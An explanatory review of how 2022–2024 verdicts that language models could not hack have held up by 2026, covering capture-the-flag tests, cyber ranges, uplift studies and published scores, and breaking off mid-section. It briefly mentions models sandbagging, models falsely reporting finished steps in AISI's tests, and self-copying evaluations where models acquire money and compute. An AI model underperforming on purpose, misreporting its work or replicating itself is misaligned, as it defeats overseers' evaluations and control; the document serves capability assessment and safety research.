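# How well early verdicts that AI could not hack have held up, 2022 to 2026

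## How a language model's hacking ability is tested and judged

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to continue the text a user gives it. Computer code is also text, so the models that reached the public from late 2022 onwards could read and write programs, and people soon asked whether they could also break into computers. Most of the answers published between 2022 and 2024 were, in effect, that they could not do so to any great extent. Answers had changed by 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

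A verdict here is a published judgement, made at a stated time, about what a model or class of models can or cannot do. Old and new verdicts are hard to compare because the people who made them often ran different tests, gave the models different tools and meant different things by "hacking".

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. A model may be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at building exploits. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so there is no fix to install. A one-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some users have not yet patched. Attacking a one-day is usually easier because someone else has already found the flaw.

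### Who gives the verdicts and what rests on them

Many verdicts come from developers, who publish a system card with each major model, which reports the tests they ran and the risks they found. Government institutes run tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), reported on five public models in May 2024 and warned that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe". Academics publish verdicts in papers. Working security professionals also form opinions, based more on daily use than on controlled tests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, the authorised attacking of a system to find its weaknesses. Only 38.4% of those who answered the question thought models could push an attack deeper into a network on their own or with limited human checking.

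The developers' verdicts have the most immediate consequences because the companies have tied them to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or government has said stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. One way for a model to be "Critical" is to find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. If the test scores fall short of the level that suggests High, an internal advisory group may recommend doing nothing further. A developer that underestimates a model's ability can therefore release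 the model without the safeguards it promised.

Judging a model capable of hacking delays the developer's work and costs it money. OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical, so it delayed parts of the model's development and release and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Developers can also change the thresholds for these verdicts. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework.

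Other companies have set different thresholds. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, compares them. Most are based on uplift, which is how much better a person does with a model than without it, or on autonomy, which is how much a model does without human help. Amazon's threshold is material uplift for a moderately skilled attacker in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. One of Meta's is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection. A model could stay below both thresholds and still hack a good deal, so "below the threshold" is a much weaker claim than "cannot hack", though the two are easily confused.

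Governments use verdicts less formally. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses.

### Five ways of testing

Expert red teaming is the oldest approach. A red team is a group of people who probe a system as an adversary would. For AI models, they are often outside experts who get access before release. An expert might show the model a piece of code, ask whether it has a flaw, and judge whether the answer would have saved an attacker time. OpenAI drew on such tests for its 2023 verdict on GPT-4. Red teaming catches things nobody thought to put in a standard test, but it depends on the experts' imagination and patience, and a second team cannot easily repeat it on the next model. Experts who only chat with the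 model also learn little about what it would do with tools.

Capture the flag, or CTF, comes from hacking competitions. The solver must find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. In one kind of challenge that AISI describes, the flag is in a file, and the solver must write a script that generates a QR code to read it. Scoring is automatic, since the flag is either right or wrong. AISI's 2024 set had 83 public challenges for school pupils, 12 public challenges for university students and 10 private challenges. AISI wrote the private ones itself because solutions to public challenges may be in a model's training data, in which case the model may succeed only by remembering them.

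To attempt a CTF, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, see results and try again. AISI's scaffold gave the models a command line, a Python interpreter and the ability to edit files. Building a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Frontier Model Forum notes that there is no standard for elicitation, which makes scores from different developers hard to compare. A CTF also tells the solver that there is a flaw and what counts as success, which real attackers are not told. Single puzzles don't test whether a model can string steps together, so CTF scores overstate the models' ability in this respect. Irregular, a security-testing company, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors.

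Cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal, are meant to fill that gap. One range, "The Last Ones", which AISI outlines in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders and lacks much of the usual defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Success on such a range is evidence of how a model would perform against small, weakly defended networks, but not against well-defended ones.

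Testers can also have a model look for flaws in real software or a real system. When AISI tried this with several leading models, each found something worth patching, and one of the weaknesses took five separate steps to exploit. These tests are realistic, but the testers have no complete list of the flaws to score against. If a model finds nothing, they do not know whether it missed a flaw or there was none within reach, so they cannot give it a meaningful percentage score. If it reports fifty flaws, someone has to check which are genuine, and a headline about the genuine ones may leave out that work.

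These methods mainly test the model, whereas a human uplift study tests people, giving the model to some of them and not others. Yu and colleagues put 40 testers into 20 pairs matched for experience, let one member of each pair use an AI coding agent, and gave everyone eight hours on identical copies of a test network. They scored each finding by severity. The assisted testers averaged 65.95 points and the unassisted ones 26.75, although the highest individual score, 158, went to an unassisted tester. The agent running alone scored 76, above the average of either group, but never gained a foothold on the internal network, which 13 of the 20 assisted testers and 3 of the 20 unassisted ones did. A verdict on that model's hacking ability would be quite different depending on whether it was based on the points, the depth of access or the gain to the human. The study covered only one model and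 one network. Such studies are also slow and expensive, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* adds that the set-up needed for a rigorous study removes some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, such as choosing a target.

Some verdicts rest on a comparison with an older model instead of directly on any of these. A developer may skip the deeper testing if a new model scores no higher than an older one it has already judged acceptable. This saves work and is often sensible, but any error in the verdict on the older model carries over to the verdict on the new one.

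### What a failed test can prove

A success is straightforward evidence that the model can do the task, but a failure is harder to interpret. The early verdicts were mostly about failures.

Some of the trouble is plain arithmetic. Suppose a model has probability *p* of succeeding at a task on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

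1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A tester who tries once will therefore most likely see a failure, even though an attacker who tries ten times will more likely than not get in. The number of attempts also affects published scores. AISI's 2024 tests gave each model three attempts at a challenge and counted it as solved if any of them worked, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt would get credit 27% of the time.

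Assuming that attempts are independent is generous, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will fail for the same reason every time. If a model averages 10% because it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, ten more tries at each problem won't raise its score. The formula therefore gives the most that repetition can add to a given average. Against a live target, the first clumsy attempt may also alert the defenders and ruin the remaining tries.

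Small tests have a related weakness, which is that a model can fail every problem and still have a substantial success rate. A model with a true success rate *p* would fail 12 independent problems with probability (1 − *p*)^12, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 22%. A score of zero out of 12 therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a model that solves about 22% of such problems. Against ten similar targets, that model would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Lowering the bound from 22% to 5% would take 59 failures in a row. AISI's university-level set has 12 problems, though the models did not score zero on it.

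A test with many problems can still underestimate a model if the testers don't draw out its full ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to know when elicitation is as good as it could be. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one class in its original test. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

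The token budget also affects how well a model scores. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and testers cap how many a model may use. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest work first. The cap has a large effect on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

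A model may also fail because it refuses. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, so counting refusals as failures can understate a model's hacking ability. OpenAI's framework calls for testing versions that almost never refuse. Models might conceivably underperform on purpose as well, which testers call sandbagging. Sometimes a model fails before it reaches the part of the test that matters. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's range for industrial control systems because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing section, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

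Barnett and Thiergart's position seems logically right but somewhat too strong as a practical guide. They grant that when the concern is misuse by people rather than AI systems acting on their own, testers need only do better than the attackers would, which is hard but possible in principle. We can learn a fair amount from a failed test if it covered many varied problems, with a strong scaffold, several attempts, few refusals and a budget large enough that the score had stopped climbing. AISI now checks for that last condition and treats any score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. Even a careful result becomes outdated as scaffolds and prompting methods improve after release, sometimes quickly. Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers treat an assessment as valid for a limited time.

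### Three standards for whether a verdict held up

Suppose a company tests its Model A in June 2024 on twelve network-attack problems, giving it one attempt at each, a basic scaffold and a small token budget. The model solves none, and the company announces that Model A cannot attack a network without human help.

Under the most lenient standard, "true as tested," a verdict passes if the model performed as described under the conditions used. This verdict passes because anyone who repeats the test gets a score of roughly zero again.

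"True of the model" is a stricter standard, because the verdict must hold for Model A at its best on that date, with the tools and methods then available. If an outside team takes the same model in August, builds a better scaffold from parts available to anyone in June, allows ten attempts per problem and solves four of the twelve, the verdict fails. The case would be much less clear if the team had relied on a technique invented in 2026, since a tester in 2024 could not have used it. Some early verdicts may be impossible to settle by this standard, because nobody retested the model while it was still available.

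A verdict meets the criterion "Still true of later models" if it also holds for the models that came after the one it was about. A year later, the company's Model B solves eleven of the twelve with the original scaffold and one attempt at each, so the verdict fails again. This is in one way unfair to the company, which made no claim about Model B, but people who write rules or plan defences tend to need an answer that lasts longer than one product.

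The company could have avoided being proved wrong later by reporting only that Model A solved none of twelve problems in one attempt each, but that would have been of little use to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

A newer version of a model can pass a test very soon after an earlier version fails it. AISI found that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, after the earlier checkpoint had failed it.

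## What was said between 2022 and 2024

### Codex, 2021 and 2022

The record begins in 2021 with Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on public code to write programs from English descriptions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the model's developers considered whether criminals could use it. They concluded from their own testing that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". Malware is software written to do harm. The verdict applied only to the models' "current level of capability". The developers expected more powerful models to bring further advances, so they called for continued study.

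Little research on AI hacking appeared in 2022. The two studies that come closest, one by academics and one from OpenAI, tested skills that an attacker would need but did not have a model attack anything.

Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?*, tested how well Codex could work out what an unfamiliar program does. Attackers do this to find weaknesses, and defenders to understand malware. Often they have only the compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. A decompiler turns it back into something like the original code, usually without the comments and names that made the original easy to follow.

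The researchers showed Codex a program followed by a single question, such as what the program was for. They wrote many of the programs themselves, so that Codex could not have seen them in training, and added some real malware. To make the task harder, they replaced the names in the code with random letters, or compiled the program and decompiled it. In an informal trial with one short program, Codex correctly stated its purpose when the names were replaced but got it wrong from the decompiled version.

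Over the whole study, Codex answered 72,754 of 136,260 questions correctly, or 53%. Many were true-or-false questions, on which blind guessing would get about half right. Pearce and colleagues still found it "astonishing" that a model with no training for the task did so well. They concluded that language models were "not yet ready for zero-shot reverse engineering", meaning without worked examples or extra training. They noted that Codex could take in only 4,098 tokens at once, too few for many real programs, and that they had left whole classes of program untested. They thought language models could become useful for this work.

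OpenAI's July 2022 study, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), applied a technique that engineers use for safety-critical systems. Analysts list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood. Because nobody yet understood what models like Codex could do or how they failed, the team measured Codex's abilities before rating the hazards.

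Codex could handle short, familiar programming requests. It could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it never produced correct code for tasks in which several processes had to run at once without interfering with each other. Whether the code was correct often depended on a single word in the request.

These weaknesses shaped the risk ratings. The team considered the hazard that malicious people could use Codex to build aerospace or weapons systems that had previously taken the resources of a state. They put this in the highest category for severity and the lowest for likelihood, because Codex could not yet write code "beyond tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks". They described the risk as "not high given its noted limitations, but may increase as the model advances". They gave a worse rating to the more ordinary hazard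 that Codex might add more bugs to code that already contained a small one, and that the programmer might then release insecure software. Before any safeguards, this hazard fell into the band that called for stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately.

The examples that Khlaaf and colleagues published do not include a separate rating for hacking. They clearly had hacking in mind, since their proposed safeguards include removing code related to zero-day exploits from the training data and refusing requests for attack code. But their finding is about Codex's programming, and any conclusion about hacking is an inference from it.

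### GPT-4 and Gemini, 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 System Card* said the model "doesn't improve upon existing tools for reconnaissance, vulnerability exploitation, and network navigation". Reconnaissance is gathering information about a target, and network navigation is moving between machines after getting in. OpenAI judged GPT-4 less effective than existing tools for harder work, such as finding new vulnerabilities. It attributed this to the model's tendency to "hallucinate", or state false things as though they were true, and to its limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once.

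The evidence came from red teaming by outside security specialists, whom OpenAI hired to see how far GPT-4 could help them find, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. The model could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough to fit in the context window, but it "performed poorly at building exploits" for them. OpenAI's account does not give the number of experts, programs or attempts, or a score to compare with those of later models.

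OpenAI's judgement of GPT-4 was more mixed for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. GPT-4 struggled with factual work such as listing targets, so the experts did not consider it a ready-made upgrade to existing methods. Given enough background on a target, however, it drafted convincing messages, and one expert used it to write emails aimed at a company's employees. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4 might speed up some parts of an operation, such as summarising stolen data. The card's introduction describes GPT-4's cyber capabilities as "not vastly superior" to those of earlier language models, and does not compare them with hacking tools.

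In a separate test described in the same card, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and gather resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. The test touched on hacking because one task was a phishing attack, an attempt to deceive a particular person with a fraudulent message. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own.

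OpenAI attached large caveats to this result. ARC had worked with early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task). It never had the final version, which had a longer context window and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model itself before "a reliable judgement" of such risks was possible. OpenAI set no comparable condition in its section on cybersecurity, although it also named the context window as one of the model's two main limits in that area.

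Google published *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on Gemini 1.0, in December 2023, while its tests for dangerous capabilities, including cybersecurity, were still under way. It added the results in a revised report in April 2024. Google had given three versions of Gemini a range of CTF challenges and access to a command line. The two based on Ultra, the largest model, solved "various entry-level, tactical challenges", but all three "struggled with challenges involving longer-range exploration and planning".

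Google also tested whether the models could recognise security fixes and spot vulnerabilities in the source code of individual functions. Their accuracy at both was "notably low". Google reported these results in a few sentences in a table, without giving scores or the number of challenges or attempts. It promised more detail in a later paper and described its tests as an early warning system, meant to show where to invest in safety next.

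Outside groups also tested Gemini Ultra, including its cyber capabilities. They had several weeks with a version from December 2023. Google wanted them to do most of this testing with the safety filters on, to see what an ordinary user would encounter. Like refusals, filters can make a model look less capable than it is.

*Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity*, from the American think tank the Atlantic Council, also compared AI with existing tools. Its researchers went through the phases of a cyberattack and asked where AI would help. They expected it to help both novices and experts with social engineering, and thought that models could speed up the gathering of public information about targets, especially for attackers with few resources. They found less evidence of anything new in other phases. They wrote that language models "do not appear to outperform existing tools at vulnerability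 discovery", but added that this was an area of ongoing development and therefore of potential risk.

### Conflicting results in spring 2024

In April 2024 Meta, the developer of the Llama models, published *CyberSecEval 2*, a suite of security tests for language models. One part tested how well models could exploit vulnerabilities in small test programs. Models with coding ability did better than those without, but none was proficient. Meta's researchers concluded that language models "in their present states" were not likely to disrupt attack and defence in this area. Meta released the tests as open-source benchmarks, and Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, later reran some of them.

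In the same month, computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published a very different result. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) gave its verdict in the title, and that verdict was unusual for the time. The researchers gave ten language models tools to exploit real, publicly known vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, failing on only two. The other models, including GPT-3.5 and several open-source ones, and two widely used security scanners exploited none.

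To check for memorisation, the researchers looked separately at the 11 vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 exploited nine of them, or 82%. One of the two failures may have had little to do with hacking skill, since the vulnerability was described in Chinese and the researchers' instructions were in English. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", an ability that appears in a larger model but was not visible in smaller ones. They said that more research was needed to investigate this and to draw conclusions about models they had not tested.

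The main limit on their finding is that GPT-4 had a written description of each vulnerability. Tom's Hardware reported in *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities* that its success rate fell to 7% when it had to identify the flaw before exploiting it. GPT-4 was thus good at exploiting known vulnerabilities but poor at finding them unaided. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 verdict that the model was weak at finding new vulnerabilities. It is much harder to reconcile with the verdict's other claim, that GPT-4 was no improvement on existing tools for exploitation, because the existing tools in this experiment scored zero.

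The Meta and Illinois results do not directly contradict each other, because Meta's tasks used small test programs, while Illinois's used real software and included a description of the flaw. Still, someone who read only the Meta paper that April would have formed quite a different idea of what language models could do from someone who read only the Illinois paper.

In May 2024 AISI, the British government's institute, reported results for five public models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them. The models had three attempts at each of the CTF challenges described earlier. The best models solved more than half of the 83 challenges meant for school pupils. On the 12 for university students, for which AISI gave them specialised software, they sometimes reverse engineered a file but made no progress on other kinds of problem. Cryptography challenges were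 the hardest overall. AISI concluded that the models could solve simple challenges but "struggled with university-level problems".

The models did about as well on the ten private challenges, so AISI considered it unlikely that they had simply remembered published solutions.

AISI also tested how well models could work on their own, using software engineering tasks rather than hacking tasks. The Purple and Blue models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that an expert could finish in under an hour. Neither completed any of the longer tasks, which could take an expert up to 20 hours. They often began with a sensible plan, then failed to test their work properly or correct an early mistake, and sometimes they reported finishing steps they had not finished. Google had described similar trouble with planning over longer tasks.

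AISI called its results a "snapshot" and said its tests might not reflect real use, since people might use the models in ways it had not anticipated. It also said the CTFs were educational exercises and might not cover the most relevant skills. It was already building longer and more realistic cyber tests with government security experts.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024

By August 2024 OpenAI had replaced the prose verdict of the GPT-4 card with scores and a formal risk rating. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports tests of the model on 172 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. GPT-4o had standard security tools and ten attempts at each task, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the school-level tasks, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones.

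OpenAI also reported that GPT-4o often started with a reasonable strategy and could correct errors in its code, but tended to stay with that strategy after it had stopped working. In other cases, it failed because it missed the key insight, carried out a good plan badly, or printed files so large that they filled its context window. OpenAI wrote that it had tried various ways to get the best performance in each risk category, "including custom training where relevant", but did not say whether it had used custom training for the cyber tests.

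OpenAI rated GPT-4o's cyber risk as low on this evidence. In the system card's scorecard, it explained that the model did not advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities enough to "meet our medium risk threshold".

Some later accounts wrongly give GPT-4o's cybersecurity rating as medium, which was its overall rating. Under the framework OpenAI then used, a model's overall rating was the highest of its ratings in four categories. GPT-4o was borderline medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and autonomy.

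OpenAI added an outside assessment by METR, an organisation that tests how well models act on their own. METR ran a simple agent built on GPT-4o through 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and other fields, and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. This finding is only relative to an older model, and hacking was just one of several subjects tested.

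The last major verdict of the period came in November 2024, when the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) published the results of their joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had let them test the model before its release on October 22. Each institute ran its own cyber tests and compared the model with its earlier version and GPT-4o.

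The British institute used 47 tasks, 32 of them private and 15 from a public competition. Experts rated each by the skill it required. The lowest level was a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security. An "apprentice" had one to three years of professional experience in security, and a "practitioner" had three to ten. With ten attempts per task, the new Sonnet solved 90% of the non-expert tasks, against 82% for its predecessor and 52% for GPT-4o. It solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%), one more than the old Sonnet (29%), while GPT-4o solved none.

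All the models failed the three tasks that required at least practitioner-level skill in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The new Sonnet also failed all eight tasks that required at least apprentice-level skill in planning or carrying out an attack, but the institute did not draw strong conclusions from those failures because it had not designed its tasks to cover that area thoroughly.

The British testers then helped the model with three tasks that had proved too hard, to find out how much help it needed. It still completed none of them. In one, it consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the last one, even with hints. In another, the testers supplied the correct strategy and part of the code, but the model failed to write a working exploit. In the third, it correctly planned an attack on a network but could not carry it out. Such tests are informative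 about misuse because a real attacker would often work alongside the model.

The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges from four professional-level competitions. The new Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5%) in at least one of ten attempts. The best comparison model solved 14, a difference the institute judged to be smaller than the measurement error. Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, a rough measure of difficulty. None of the four models tested solved any of the 16 challenges that took the first team more than 75 minutes.

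In these tests, GPT-4o succeeded in 19% of single attempts on Cybench, whereas according to OpenAI's card it solved 1% of professional-level tasks when given ten attempts. The two figures are not directly comparable. The institute tested an August 2024 version of the model with different tools and tasks, and some Cybench challenges are easy enough that a human team solved them within minutes. Even so, the two documents evidently used "professional-level" to mean different things.

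The institutes did not combine their scores into a single rating. They called their work a "partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time" and warned against reading it as a sign that the model was safe to release. They also said their tests might understate the model's ability, for several reasons. They had only a short time with the model, so users would probably find better ways to use it. Running the model cost much less than paying a person to do the same work, and an attacker could spend the difference on more attempts. The British institute had tried only one type of agent, and the model's scores had risen when the institute fixed faults in its tools, which suggested that further gains were possible.

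However, simply letting the model run for longer would probably not have helped much. The American institute stopped each attempt after 100 messages and calculated that a limit of 50 would have lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. Both institutes expected models to improve and wrote that they would need harder and more realistic tests.

### The verdicts in brief

The table covers the verdicts from 2022 to 2024 that rest on tests of particular models.

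| Date | Source and model | Test | Verdict | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 | Pearce and colleagues: Codex | 136,260 questions about programs; 53% correct | "not yet ready for zero-shot reverse engineering" | Short inputs; many kinds of program untested |
| Jul 2022 | Khlaaf and colleagues: Codex | Programming requests of rising difficulty; no hacking | Risk from building dangerous systems "not high" | May rise as the model advances |
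| Mar 2023 | OpenAI: GPT-4 | Expert red teaming; no scores | "doesn't improve upon existing tools" for exploitation | Hallucination and a limited context window given as causes |
| Dec 2023, revised Apr 2024 | *Gemini*: Gemini 1.0 models | CTFs with a command line; no scores | Solved entry-level challenges; struggled with longer ones | Details promised in a later paper |
| Apr 2024 | *CyberSecEval 2*: several models | Exploitation of small test programs | Not likely to disrupt attack and defence | "in their present states" |
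| Apr 2024 | *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*: ten models | Real one-days, with descriptions | GPT-4 exploited 87%, the others none | Other models need more research |
| May 2024 | AISI: five unnamed models | 83 school-level, 12 university-level and 10 private CTFs; three attempts | "struggled with university-level problems" | A "snapshot"; real use may differ |
| Aug 2024 | *GPT-4o System Card*: GPT-4o | 172 CTFs; ten attempts; 19%, 0% and 1% by level | Cyber risk low | Rating relative to OpenAI's own threshold |
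| Nov 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI: upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47 British challenges and 40 from Cybench; ten attempts | 90% of non-expert tasks, 36% of apprentice tasks, 32.5% of Cybench | Partial, brief, and may understate ability |

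## Later results in hacking competitions and simulated networks

### Cybench and other sets of challenges

Cybench, the set of 40 challenges that the American institute used in late 2024, has a long run of roughly comparable scores because developers kept reporting results on it as their models improved. Zhang, Perry and colleagues released it in August 2024 with their paper *Cybench*. The largest of the four competitions that supplied the challenges drew 4,493 teams. The first team to solve each challenge took between 2 minutes and 24 hours 54 minutes. Those teams were the fastest of hundreds or thousands, so an ordinary professional would usually need much longer.

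The researchers gave eight models the files for each challenge and a command line. In a second round, they split each challenge into steps and guided the models with a question about each step. The table gives the share of challenges each model solved in each round, and the average share of the steps it got right.

| Model | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance | Steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
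| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score without guidance, solving seven challenges (17.5%). Without guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, although most attempts at the quicker ones succeeded. The guiding questions made little difference, and three models did slightly worse with them. o1-preview got almost half of the steps right but finished only a tenth of the challenges. Refusals hardly affected the scores, since only Claude 3 Opus refused, and only five times.

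Zhang and colleagues published their code and the details of all their runs, partly because their testing "did not reveal significant risks". That conclusion matched most other verdicts from that year.

According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. (Cybench did not exist in early 2024, so that date is presumably when the model was released.) Most models stayed below 25% until late 2024, and scores rose steeply in the second half of 2025.

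The early and late scores are not fully comparable. Many come from developers' system cards, and some developers ran only part of the set. The challenges are also public, so newer models may have been trained on the solutions. Some of the older scores in Irregular's series were lowered to correct for this.

Even so, later models have almost certainly solved some of the 16 challenges that took the first human team more than 75 minutes. None of the models the American institute tested in November 2024 solved any of these. The other 24 challenges make up only 60% of the set, so a model could have reached 82% without solving any of the 16 only if its developer had left out at least 11 of them.

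Irregular keeps its own challenges private, so models are less likely to have memorised the solutions. On the hard ones, which require advanced or expert skill in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. It averaged the scores of the leading models at each date and changed scaffolds over time, so the rise does not measure improvement in the models alone.

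Live competitions also make memorisation unlikely, because the organisers usually write new challenges. GPT-5 entered elite CTF competitions in 2025, and in one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the humans. It placed directly between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world, with the third-ranked team ahead of it. Strong teams sometimes do badly, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 is as good as either, but it puts the model well above the level described in any of the 2024 verdicts.

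These results are most relevant to the joint verdict of November 2024, which was based partly on the same 40 challenges. They are not comparable with OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o, which came from a different set of 172 challenges.

### The British institute's graded tasks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems and covers models released up to October 2025. Models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

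The 50% is an average success rate, whereas the 36% that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on apprentice tasks in November 2024 came from a more lenient measure. AISI gave Sonnet credit for a task if any of ten attempts worked, so the modest gap between the two figures may understate the advance.

Better testing accounts for some of the rise. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, which raised its success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate. But 10 points is a small part of the rise from 10% to 50%. Larger token budgets probably explain little of it. When AISI later charted apprentice-level scores for models going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, it limited them all to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The older models still did badly,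 which suggests that the early verdicts described a real weakness.

By spring 2026, AISI's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time when AISI first tested it, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the success rates in AISI's next round of tests as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The technology news site The Decoder adds that the gap between the top two was within the margin of error, and that every leading model had been able to solve all the basic tasks since at least February. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six tasks that AISI thought would take an expert eight hours or more, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

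In November 2024, every model failed the three tasks that required at least practitioner-level skill in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, although three tasks were a weak basis for a general conclusion. Later models clearly do better, and now complete most tasks at the next level up. AISI's May 2024 verdict that models "struggled with university-level problems" is harder to check against later results, because AISI now grades its tasks by professional experience and a university-level problem could fall into more than one of the new grades.

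The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers self-copying. ARC had found in 2023 that GPT-4 could not copy itself to new machines without help. AISI tested models on 11 simplified versions of tasks that self-copying would require, such as obtaining computing power. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, which fits ARC's finding. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They were better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there.

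Models did much worse in AISI's tests on a cyber range. Completing the range required finding nine flags, each of which took a series of actions. AISI published scores for the first three, testing each separately. Models got better at finding the easiest, but they seldom found the second or third. Irregular wrote in late 2025 that models still relied on people to set goals and correct errors. The early finding that models struggled with long attacks therefore still seemed to hold at the end of 2025, even though scores on single puzzles had risen so much.

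### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network. The network has around 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts without login details, so it must obtain passwords as it moves from machine to machine. AISI built in a weak route for models to find.

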